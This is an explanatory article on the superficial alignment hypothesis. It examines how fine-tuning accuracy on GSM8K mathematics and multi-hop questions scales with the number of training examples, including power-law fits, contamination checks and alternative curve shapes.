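# Power-law gains from fine-tuning data on mathematics and multi-hop reasoning, and what they say about superficial alignment

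## What the superficial alignment hypothesis says

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a large language model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from the first stage of training, on a huge amount of ordinary text, and that the later training that turns it into an assistant adds little beyond a manner of answering. Researchers at Meta AI and three universities proposed it in 2023. In 2024, a group at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, fine-tuned models on increasingly large sets of mathematics problems and multi-hop questions, which require chaining two or more facts together. Scores kept rising well after the models had learned the answer format. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on exactly what the hypothesis claims, and its wording is fairly loose.

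### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct next token more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but developers have not yet trained it to be useful. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since the web also contains lists of questions.

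Post-training covers everything after that. Its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same training method as pretraining but on different text. People collect prompts, pair each with a response they would like to see, and train the model to reproduce those responses. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the hypothesis, includes a pair whose prompt asks whether the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, was a one-off or mass-produced. The response first says that the ship is not unique, then names the model (a YT-1300f light freighter) and goes on to sources and qualifications. A model could learn a fact from this pair (the detail about the freighter), a manner (answering first and explaining afterwards), or both, and nothing in the procedure separates the two.

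Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Current systems still follow the same basic order. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), for example, describes pretraining followed by post-training that aims to make the model an assistant.

For LIMA, pretraining used nearly two million times as much text as fine-tuning, and this difference gives the hypothesis much of its intuitive appeal. Zhou and colleagues started from the largest base model that *LLaMA* (2023) introduced, which has 65 billion parameters. *From Words to Watts* (2023), a study of the energy that such models use, reports that it was pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning set held about 750,000.

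In AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, but Zhou and colleagues use it to mean fitting a model to tasks and to users' preferences. To avoid confusion, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) prefer to call a model fitted this way "adapted" in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, though they keep the old name for the hypothesis.

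### The claim and its corollary

Zhou and colleagues write that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. A base model can write in many formats, including those of a forum quarrel, an encyclopedia entry and an exam paper. On this account, tuning makes the model usually use one subset of these formats, those of a helpful assistant.

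The definition makes two claims, one about where a model's knowledge and capabilities come from and one about what alignment teaches, and a reader can accept one without the other. For example, pretraining might supply practically every fact and arithmetical technique a model has, while tuning still teaches it something that is hardly a format, such as when to break a problem into parts. The definition also does not specify what proportion "almost entirely" means, so finding that a model had learned one new thing in post-training would not do much to settle whether the hypothesis is true.

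Zhou and colleagues infer from the definition that if alignment is largely a matter of style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to "sufficiently tune" a pretrained model. This is the easiest part of the hypothesis to test because it is the only part that mentions quantity. However, they leave a crucial point vague by not saying what the tuning has to be sufficient for.

### One thousand examples

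For the experiment behind the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues assembled 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, chosen so that the prompts varied widely and the responses all had the same helpful tone. Three quarters came from community websites: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this set, without reinforcement learning, and named the result LIMA, for "less is more for alignment".

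They then gave 300 new prompts to LIMA and five other models. Crowd workers compared two responses to each prompt and marked which was better, or that neither was significantly better. They preferred LIMA's response or called a tie in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then the strongest model available. The figure was 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Workers strictly preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases, but the result was still startling for a model tuned on a thousand examples.

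In the comparison most relevant to the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues tuned the same base model on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, an existing instruction dataset. Workers tended to prefer LIMA, although it was tuned on 52 times fewer examples. Since both models started from the same pretraining, the difference must come from the tuning. But the datasets differ in quality and variety as well as size, so the comparison shows that a small careful dataset can beat a large careless one, not that a larger careful one would have brought no further gain. A separate test with a smaller model is relevant to that second question, since larger datasets did not improve its rated helpfulness.

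Two smaller results fit the idea that tuning brings out what is already there. The researchers graded LIMA's responses to 20 prompts unlike anything in its training set and judged 45% excellent and another 35% acceptable, close to its results on familiar kinds of request. When they added 30 multi-turn conversations to the original 1,000 examples, the share of excellent turns in test dialogues rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model how to hold one, so it more likely learned the relevant patterns in pretraining and needed only a little tuning to use them.

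All of this evidence is about which responses people prefer. Most of the test prompts asked for things like advice, recipes, stories and letters, and had no answer key. A worker could reasonably prefer a response without checking every statement in it. According to *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, in the newsletter Interconnects, LIMA dealt with alignment and style, and such gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities.

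### Why the number of examples became a test

If every response in a training set works through the problem in steps and then gives the answer on its own line, a few dozen examples show that format as well as ten thousand do. Problem-solving skill is different because each new problem may require a step that the earlier ones did not. Researchers can test whether tuning only selects a format or also builds skill by tuning copies of one base model on 100 examples, 1,000, 5,000 and so on, and measuring the accuracy of each copy. If tuning only selects a format, accuracy should saturate early, meaning that more examples bring no measurable improvement, whereas it should keep rising if tuning builds skill.

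In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) of Scale AI took the hypothesis to include the claim that a small number of examples can saturate a model's performance on a given task. This is stronger than what Zhou and colleagues wrote, because a model can be sufficiently tuned before its performance stops improving, and "a given task" is broader than conversation with users. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace this reading to undefined terms in the original. They say critics assume that if a model already has the knowledge and capabilities for a task, its performance should saturate very easily.

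The assumption is understandable, because if a model already has the ability and lacks only the format, it is unclear what the five-thousandth example could add. But a model may have an ability and use it unreliably, in which case more examples could help without teaching it anything new. The data-quantity test cannot rule this out, since performance would rise with more data whether the examples taught a new ability or made an existing one more reliable.

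A flat curve is ambiguous too. The clearest demonstration is in a paper that Zhou and colleagues cite in support of their corollary, *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (2021). Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues tuned T5, an earlier family of language models, on between 32 and 2,048 examples of twelve tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with no supporting text, adding examples across that range changed the score by less than 2 points, while moving up to the next larger model roughly doubled it. They explain that knowing other answers does not help a model name the capital of Micronesia if it has never encountered the name Palikir. Accuracy on TriviaQA levelled off because the added examples taught the model nothing useful for other questions, and it stayed low, at about 11 or 12% for the 800-million-parameter model.

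When the answer was in a passage supplied with the question, the same model's score on one benchmark, SQuAD 2, rose from 39.4 with 32 examples to 70.5 with 512 and 78.9 with 2,048. So the cited work only partly supports the corollary. Kirstain and colleagues found that a few hundred examples could be remarkably valuable, but also that the benefit of adding more depends heavily on the task.

### Mathematics problems and multi-hop questions

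A fair test needs tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong, and enough training examples to measure performance across a wide range of dataset sizes. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), meets both needs. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems (*LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, 2024). People wrote the problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

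In one item, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the problem asks for her total over the two months. The version that Raghavendra and colleagues used for training breaks the solution into small questions:

- How many clips did she sell in May? 48 / 2 = 24.
- How many in April and May together? 48 + 24 = 72.

A delimiter and the final answer, 72, come after the explanation. A grader can check that number automatically, regardless of how pleasant the explanation is to read.

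Even here format and skill are not cleanly separate. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to write out its solutions, it solved 20.6% of the test problems. Tuned to give the bare answer, it solved 5.2%. Writing in steps is a format, and on mathematics it is worth a good deal of accuracy, so some early improvement on GSM8K is what a defender of the hypothesis would expect. The awkward part is improvement that goes on after the model has learned to write in steps. There were signs of it well before anyone stated the hypothesis: Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 would need at least a hundred times more training data to solve 80% of the problems. (The best models have long since passed that mark, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) counts GSM8K among the benchmarks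 that researchers are retiring. It remains useful for watching a small base model improve.)

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 113,000 question-answer pairs from Wikipedia that test multi-hop reasoning, in which the reader has to combine several documents. One question asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first hop is to identify her as Shirley Temple, and the second is to find that she was Chief of Protocol. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, split questions like this into their separate hops. They found that leading systems often answered the full question correctly while failing the parts, which makes a correct final answer weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems.

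Raghavendra and colleagues joined the separate hops into step-by-step responses and trained models on them. Their printed sample for the Shirley Temple question shows that a response can be correctly formatted and still be wrong, because it ends, apparently by mistake, with "Chief of Staff". The problem about Natalia's clips contains every number needed to solve it, but a multi-hop question without accompanying documents also requires the model to recall facts. If the finding about TriviaQA carries over, more examples should do little to improve that recall, and a steady rise in accuracy would more plausibly come from better chaining of the steps.

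If accuracy on both tasks keeps rising, a critic will conclude that post-training builds ability and that the hypothesis is false. A defender can reply that Zhou and colleagues wrote about formats for interacting with users, tested their idea on chat, and made no claim about arithmetic. But their original definition does not restrict "capabilities" in this way, and others have since applied the idea to reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples teaches a model to format a reasoning ability it already has.

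Do the continuing gains refute the superficial alignment hypothesis, or do they fall outside its scope? The answer matters beyond the wording of a 2023 paper. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the difference between bringing out latent abilities and teaching new ones as essential to evaluating models and to safety. If a modest set of examples can bring out an ability that a base model doesn't ordinarily show, tests of the base model alone will understate what its users could get from it.

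## The 2024 experiment: accuracy against the number of examples

Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics and multi-hop questions kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, up to their largest training sets. The curve they fitted for Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, rises from about 36% on GSM8K with 100 training problems to about 62% with the full 7,500. Such a large gain after the first hundred examples would be surprising if fine-tuning only selected a format. The exact shape of the curve is much less certain than the rise itself.

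### Models, data and training

The experiment used three families of openly available base models, Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 and Mistral AI's Mistral. The researchers avoided versions already tuned to follow instructions, since these had probably trained heavily on the same kinds of task. For most of the curves they used the smallest models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B ("7B" means 7 billion parameters). They trained copies on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many of these sizes as each dataset allowed, and kept the untuned model as a baseline.

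| Task | Training data | Examples available | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 7,500 | GSM8K test problems |
| Multi-hop questions | SubQA | 2,700 | 100 held-out SubQA questions |
| Coding | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | HumanEval+ |
| Instruction following | Conifer (hard messages) | 5,000 | IFEval |
| Instruction following | Dolly | 15,000 | IFEval |

HumanEval+ tests whether a model can write short, working programs, and IFEval tests whether it follows instructions that a program can check. Most of the argument against the hypothesis relies on mathematics and multi-hop questions, where the researchers also examined the steps of each wrong answer.

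Each copy trained for three epochs, or passes through its examples, and training adjusted all of the model's parameters. The batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each adjustment, grew with the dataset. For the smaller models it was 2 for sets of up to 100 examples, 8 for sets of up to 1,000, and 16 for larger sets. Varying it was sensible, because Raghavendra and colleagues had found that batch size made a big difference on small sets. But two points on a curve can therefore differ in batch size as well as in the amount of data, and the larger sets also gave the model more training steps.

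To isolate what fine-tuning added, the researchers tested the models without few-shot examples (solved problems placed in the prompt for a model to imitate). The models chose tokens with a little randomness and a mild penalty for repeating tokens. The penalty may have reduced accuracy in arithmetic, since a solution often has to repeat a number. These settings were the same for every dataset size, so they should affect the height of a curve more than its slope.

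### The multi-hop set

No ready-made training set existed for the multi-hop task, so the researchers adapted SubQA, a test set by Tang and colleagues. It contains 1,000 "bridge" questions from HotpotQA. To write a bridge question, a crowd worker looked at two Wikipedia paragraphs, one of which mentioned the subject of the other, and asked something that required both to answer. The shared subject is the bridge. In the question about the actress from *Kiss and Tell*, the bridge is Shirley Temple, whom the question never names.

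Tang and colleagues used a small model to split each question at the bridge, and simple rules to find the intermediate answer. Annotators then corrected the results and removed questions that didn't need two hops. Each of the 1,000 questions was thus paired with two one-hop questions and their answers.

Raghavendra and colleagues randomly set aside 100 of the full multi-hop questions as their test. The other 900 gave them 2,700 training examples: the 900 questions themselves, with the two hops written out as a step-by-step response, and 1,800 one-hop questions. Only a third of the training examples were therefore multi-hop. If the smaller training sets were random samples of the whole, a set of 100 examples included only about 33 that showed how to chain two facts.

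The task is also harder than the one Tang and colleagues set. Their systems received ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each question, two relevant and eight distracting. The prompts that Raghavendra and colleagues print contain only the question, so the model has to recall the facts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the answers against a key, because simple text matching would have rejected correct answers worded differently and accepted responses that merely mentioned the right name.

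### Reading the exponent

The researchers fitted each curve with a power law:

P = aD^(1/b)

P is accuracy in percent, D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the measured points. The constant a is the accuracy the formula gives for a single example. The constant b is the number of times the data must double for accuracy to double, because multiplying D by 2^b multiplies D^(1/b) by 2. A smaller b means a steeper proportional rise. The table lists the published coefficients for the small models and the factor, calculated from b, by which each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy.

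| Task | Model | a | b | Factor per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3-8B | 19.47 | 7.66 | 1.09 |
| Mathematics | Mistral-7B | 8.14 | 4.97 | 1.15 |
| Mathematics | Llama-2-7B | 4.21 | 5.47 | 1.14 |
| Multi-hop | Llama-3-8B | 11.54 | 7.77 | 1.09 |
| Multi-hop | Mistral-7B | 5.40 | 7.75 | 1.09 |
| Multi-hop | Llama-2-7B | 8.27 | 9.39 | 1.08 |

Take Llama-3-8B on mathematics. The following scores are calculations from its coefficients, not measurements:

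- With 100 examples, 19.47 × 100^(1/7.66) is about 36%.
- With 1,000 examples, the formula gives about 48%.
- With 7,500 examples, it gives about 62%.

Doubling the data multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/7.66), or about 1.09, whether the number of examples goes from 100 to 200 or from 3,750 to 7,500. Doubling the accuracy would take about 200 times as much data.

Later doublings of the training set add more accuracy than earlier ones. Going from 100 to 200 problems adds 3.4 percentage points, while going from 3,750 to 7,500 adds 5.4. But the second gain took 3,750 new problems and the first took only 100, so an extra problem near the end of the curve adds less than a twentieth of what it adds near the beginning.

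The lead author's later work emphasises how expensive further gains are. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, take the power law to mean that data requirements "increase drastically" for each further gain. In *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, Raghavendra describes fine-tuning beyond the first small amount as useful but expensive for the marginal improvement it brings. Neither remark contradicts the 2024 paper, because a gain that is too expensive to be worth pursuing still counts against the claim that a few examples saturate performance.

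The mathematics fit can be compared with a published measurement at 1,000 examples. In a separate comparison with a model tuned on LIMA's chat data, Llama-3-8B tuned on 1,000 GSM8K problems solved 46.5% of the test problems. The formula gives 48%, which is a good match for a curve with two constants.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the base model. The fit puts Llama-3-8B at 36% with 100 training problems, while Llama-2-7B, which is nearly the same size but from an earlier generation, reaches only about 22% with all 7,500. Raghavendra and colleagues report that the curves of different models never cross. A better pretraining run made more difference here than 75 times as much fine-tuning data, as a defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis would expect. However, the difference in pretraining doesn't explain why every curve slopes upwards.

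Testing without examples in the prompt may also hide some of what a base model can do. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models with five solved GSM8K problems in each prompt. The untuned Llama-3-8B solved 50.2% of the test problems, slightly more than the copy trained on 1,000 problems solved when its prompt contained no examples. The two tests differ in other ways (Zhang and colleagues used no randomness in generating answers, for instance), so a gap of a few points means little. Still, five examples in the prompt seem to have helped the base model about as much as training on 1,000 examples did.

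This makes it harder to read the first half of the curve as the growth of a new ability. This objection is weaker for the second half, because the fitted accuracy for the full training set is about 12 points above the five-example score.

### Larger models

Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models from the two Llama families, up to 70 billion parameters, to see how model size affects the curves. They limited the number of 70B runs because of the cost. The coefficients below are theirs, and the percentages for 100 examples and for the full training set are calculated from those coefficients.

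| Model | Mathematics: a | b | 100 → 7,500 examples | Multi-hop: a | b | 100 → 2,700 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18.18 | 7.28 | 34% → 62% | 10.81 | 6.91 | 21% → 34% |
| Llama-3-70B | 32.07 | 9.07 | 53% → 86% | 23.58 | 8.37 | 41% → 61% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.92 | 6.11 | 10% → 21% | 8.37 | 9.33 | 14% → 20% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.63 | 7.28 | 20% → 36% | 9.83 | 6.81 | 19% → 31% |
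| Llama-2-70B | 22.41 | 6.91 | 44% → 82% | 23.09 | 9.61 | 37% → 53% |

The paper concludes that larger models learn better from more data. Every comparison in the table supports this when gains are measured in percentage points. On mathematics, the fitted accuracy of Llama-3-70B rises by 32.5 points between 100 and 7,500 examples, compared with 27.7 points for Llama-3-8B.

The larger Llama-3 model gains less in proportion, however. Its b is 9.07, against 7.28 for the smaller model, so its exponent 1/b is smaller. The same increase in data multiplies its accuracy by 1.61 and the smaller model's by 1.81. This partly reflects the ceiling at 100%, since the larger model starts at 53% and cannot double its score. The larger model again gains more when the measure is the share of errors removed. According to the fits, the extra data removes about 70% of the errors that Llama-3-70B makes after 100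 examples, and about 42% of those that Llama-3-8B makes.

In the other family, Llama-2, the exponent b does not rise or fall steadily with model size. As the model grows from 7B to 70B, b rises from 6.11 to 7.28 and then falls to 6.91 on mathematics, and it falls from 9.33 to 6.81 and then rises to 9.61 on multi-hop questions. The constant a, which sets the height of the curve, does increase with each step up in size.

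Raghavendra and colleagues add that the larger models' curves bend upwards, "indicating an increasing rate of improvements with additional data". The rate can only be increasing per doubling of the data. Every exponent in the table is far below 1, and under a power law with such an exponent, each new example adds less accuracy than the one before.

They conclude from the size results that pretraining prepares a model to learn better afterwards, which gives considerable support to the superficial alignment hypothesis they are criticising. According to their Llama-3 fits, the 8B model needs about 2,500 mathematics problems to match the accuracy the 70B model reaches with 100. Both sides can agree that pretraining determines most of a model's score, but they disagree about whether the rest is only a matter of format.

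### Checking for leaked test questions

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its test problems may well be in the web text these models learned from. A model that had memorised the answers would score too high. Memorisation could even produce an apparent scaling curve if more fine-tuning on similar problems made the model better at recalling the answers.

Zhang and colleagues, who also worked at Scale AI, had built GSM1k, a set of problems that could test this. They paid annotators to write grade-school problems without help from any language model. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps. After several rounds of checking, the team kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

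GSM1k and GSM8K problems are hard to tell apart. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. Others solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. If a model does worse on GSM1k, it is therefore probably not because the new problems are harder.

Some models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, by up to 8 percentage points. The untuned Llama-3-8B fell from 50.2% on GSM8K to 44.8% on GSM1k, while Llama-3-70B fell only from 81.7% to 80.6%. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test set tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But the correlation was modest, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked questions are the whole explanation.

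Llama-3-8B, the main model in the scaling experiment, probably had a somewhat inflated GSM8K score before tuning. To see whether the rise in scores with more examples was inflated too, Raghavendra and colleagues ran their tuned copies of the model on GSM1k, which was still private, and found a similar upward trend. Memorised test answers cannot produce a rise on unpublished problems, so this check is one of the more convincing parts of the paper, although it covers only one model. Mistral-7B would have been worth testing as well, because it has the steepest mathematics curve and comes from a family in which Zhang and colleagues saw systematic signs of overfitting to GSM8K.

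The multi-hop questions have no equivalent of GSM1k. Tang and colleagues drew them from HotpotQA's public development set, and the facts behind them come from Wikipedia. (GSM1k itself can no longer serve as a clean test for new models, because anyone can now download the problems as Scale AI's *gsm1k* from the site Hugging Face.)

### How far to trust the fits

Each curve is fitted to very few points. The dataset sizes above zero allow about five for mathematics and about four for multi-hop questions, and a curve with two constants can usually fit four or five steadily rising numbers quite well. The published coefficients have no error ranges. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues plotted GSM8K accuracy against training-set size using the average of three training runs at each size, and they showed the spread, which lets readers see how much of a bump is due to chance.

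The 2024 paper fits some of the same models twice, once to compare families and once to compare sizes, which incidentally tests how stable its coefficients are. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, b is 7.66 in one fit and 7.28 in the other. For the same model on multi-hop questions, it is 7.77 and 6.91, and for Llama-2-7B on mathematics, it is 5.47 and 6.11. Perhaps the two comparisons used different sets of runs.

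Within the range of the data, the paired curves stay within about 2 points of each other because a change in a offsets the change in b. But the choice of fit matters for interpreting the exponent. On multi-hop questions, the difference in b between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B is about 1.5 with the second fit for the smaller model and only 0.6 with the first.

The multi-hop test's small size is another weakness. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of correct answers and N the number of questions. For the 46.5% on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, the standard error is 1.4 points, and a 95% interval extends 2.7 points either way. For a score of 36% on 100 questions, the standard error is 4.8 points, and the interval runs from about 27% to 45%. Even that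 interval is slightly too narrow. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

The 36% in the example is Llama-3-8B's measured multi-hop score after 1,000 examples, for which the fit gives only 28%. The same curve gives only 32% for all 2,700 examples. The interval barely covers the gap between 36% and 28%, and it probably overstates how far one score should stray from the curve, because every copy answered the same 100 questions. If those questions were unusually easy, the whole curve should have moved up along with this score. Chance differences between training runs or between sampled answers may explain some of the gap. Whatever the reason, the multi-hop coefficients are a poor guide to the score that a given number of examples will produce.

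O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) interpret similar evidence more cautiously in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They tuned models on four datasets from commercial customers. Because they had so few datasets and model sizes, they treat the direction of an effect as reliable and attach explicit uncertainty to its size. On three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, tripling the number of fresh examples improved the prediction of held-out responses in every experiment, by an amount that depended mostly on the dataset. The 2024 experiment measured accuracy on mathematics instead, but it also found improvement with more examples. The variation between datasets gives little reason to expect an exponent from GSM8K to apply to another task.

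## Whether the curve is a power law, and where it bends

A power law in accuracy must eventually fail, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The curve that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted to Llama-3-8B on mathematics would reach 100% at about 280,000 training problems, and their curve for Llama-3-70B would do so at about 30,000, only four times as many as GSM8K supplies. The true curve must bend before then. In experiments with much larger training sets, it usually bends well beyond the first thousand examples, at a point that depends on the base model and the kind of data.

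### Three shapes that look alike

Where a power law multiplies accuracy by the same factor with each doubling of the data, a log-linear relation adds the same number of percentage points, so the curve is a straight line when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the number of examples. That line also passes 100% in the end. An S-curve avoids the problem by starting slowly, steepening, and then levelling off below a ceiling. A common formula for it is:

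P = A / (1 + (M/D)^k)

P is accuracy and D is the number of training examples, as before. A is the ceiling, M is the number of examples that brings accuracy to half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness.

When D is much smaller than M, (M/D)^k is much larger than 1, so we can drop the 1 added to it. This leaves P ≈ A(D/M)^k, a power law with exponent k, which is why the left part of an S-curve looks like a power law. Around D = M, the S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, so it looks log-linear. The table compares an invented S-curve with a ceiling of 90%, M = 10,000 and k = 0.5 to the power law that matches its left end and the line that matches its middle.

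| Examples | S-curve | Power law | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 9% | −7% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 28% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 90% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 68% | 285% | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 900% | 97% |

Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the line stays within 3 points of the S-curve, so anyone who measured only that range would have trouble telling them apart.

The 2024 experiment's five measurements also cannot show whether the curve is a power law or log-linear. If the two curves for Llama-3-8B are matched at 100 and 7,500 problems, they differ by at most about 2 points in between, which is not much more than the standard error of a single GSM8K score.

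### A log-linear fit on GSM8K

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba (2023) had already described GSM8K accuracy as growing log-linearly with the amount of fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Llama-2 models on the whole GSM8K training set and on successive halvings of it, down to one thirty-second. The relation was stable from an eighth of the set, about 930 problems, upwards. That range covers only three doublings, so their result doesn't rule out a gentle power law.

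Yuan and colleagues also found that better base models gain less from each doubling of the data. Fine-tuning on the full set also improved LLaMA-33B less than LLaMA-7B, the weakest model, when compared with prompting the untuned models with eight examples. LLaMA-7B went from solving 11.0% of the test problems to 35.9%, and LLaMA-33B went from 35.6% to 54.6%. The researchers suggest that a better model has already learned more reasoning in pretraining, so it has less to learn from the fine-tuning data. A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis could give much the same explanation.

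This seems to conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues, who found that larger models gain more percentage points. The two groups may have measured different parts of an S-curve. Llama-2-7B reached 41.6% on the full training set in the Alibaba experiment, but only about 22% in the 2024 fit. A model near the bottom of an S-curve gains few points from each doubling of data, so small models that score badly under one training and testing procedure would seem to benefit less from data than large ones. This is only a guess, but the gap of about 20 points, with the same base model and training problems, shows that the curve depends heavily on procedure.

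### Extending the curves a hundredfold

*Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a much harder test of the three shapes, because the researchers had a stronger model write more problems when the real ones ran out. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on real problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 26.7% with 940 examples to 50.2% with 7,500. On MATH it doubled over the same range, from 4.2% to 8.4%, and neither curve had levelled off.

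They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to take a problem from the training set and write a new one like it. GPT-4 Turbo tried to solve each new problem, corrected the problem if necessary, and then wrote out a step-by-step solution. For example, it turned a problem about mango and coconut trees into one about an orchard with 80 apple trees, where the number of cherry trees is 4 less than a third of the number of apple trees. A third of 80 is not a whole number, so GPT-4 Turbo changed the 80 to 81.

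Models trained on 7,500 of these synthetic problems scored 49.5% on GSM8K and 7.9% on MATH, almost as well as models trained on real ones. Li and colleagues therefore expanded the sets to 960,000 examples for GSM8K (seven more doublings) and 480,000 for MATH (six more).

Their published scores can be used to check how well each shape would have predicted the results. The predictions below are calculated from curves that pass through the scores for 940 and 7,500 real examples. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100%.

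| | GSM8K, 960,000 examples | MATH, 480,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Power law (calculated) | 219% | 34% |
| Log-linear (calculated) | 105% | 17% |
| S-curve (calculated) | 92% | 29% |
| Measured, synthetic data | 82.6% | 40.6% |

None of the three curves predicts the scores on both benchmarks closely. On GSM8K, the power law and the line both predict impossible scores, and the S-curve's prediction is 9 points too high. On MATH, all three predictions are too low, and the line predicts less than half the measured score.

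The change from real to synthetic data does not explain these misses. When both are extrapolated from the scores for 940 and 7,500 synthetic examples instead, the power law predicts about 224% on GSM8K and 32% on MATH, and the line predicts about 105% and 16%. Still, the evidence that synthetic problems are as good as real ones covers only sets of up to 7,500 examples. The larger sets were generated from the same few thousand seed problems, and some of GPT-4 Turbo's solutions were presumably wrong, since the model itself scored 94.8% on GSM8K and 64.5% on MATH.

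Chance affects the MATH predictions more. Li and colleagues used 500 of the MATH test problems, so the starting score of 4.2% has a standard error of 0.9 points. If that score were 0.9 points lower, the power law would predict 54% and the S-curve 40%, while the log-linear curve would still predict only 19%. The MATH result is therefore strong evidence against the log-linear curve but hardly any evidence against the other two. On GSM8K, giving the S-curve a ceiling of 90% would lower its prediction to 85%, but this is a weak test because the ceiling is chosen after seeing the result.

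The gains per doubling are more informative than any one fit. On GSM8K, each doubling added an average of 7.8 points up to 7,500 examples and 4.6 points after that. On MATH, the average gain rose from 1.4 points to 5.4. The base model and the method of producing data were the same for both. An S-curve would produce this pattern if the model had passed the middle of the curve on GSM8K, the easier benchmark, and was still near the bottom on MATH.

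Problems with many steps offer one reason for the slow start. If a model gets each step right with probability q, and a problem has s steps, its chance of solving the whole problem is about q^s. Li and colleagues estimate that q on GSM8K was 78.9% after 7,500 synthetic examples and 94.2% after 960,000. By this formula, accuracy on two-step problems would rise from 62% to 89%, and on eight-step problems from 15% to 62%. The formula is rough, because it treats all steps as equally difficult, and measured accuracy on the longest problems fell below a curve fitted to the shorter ones. But it shows how a steady improvement in single steps can produce very different curves for easy and hard problems. (The same researchers think the gains are mostly in reliability, because the model trained on 7,500 examples already found a correct answer to 97.7% of GSM8K problems somewhere in 256 attempts.)

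### Plateaus that depend on the data

Later in 2024, in *Skywork-Math*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues at Skywork AI fine-tuned three 7B models on up to 2.5 million math problems with solutions by GPT-4. They presented the experiment partly as a test of the superficial alignment hypothesis, reasoning that if alignment only adjusts the format, a large synthetic training set should do little for mathematical reasoning.

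Performance began to plateau as the training set grew to 2.1 million problems of ordinary difficulty, then rose again after a second stage of training added 400,000 harder ones. For Mistral-7B, accuracy on the middle of MATH's five difficulty levels went from 55.5% to 60.7%, and on the hardest level from 21.5% to 25.1%. Llama-2-7B, however, lost about a point on the hardest level. The order of the problems and the extra training may also have contributed to the gains. Even so, fine-tuning could clearly still improve Mistral-7B after the gains from ordinary problems had begun to level off.

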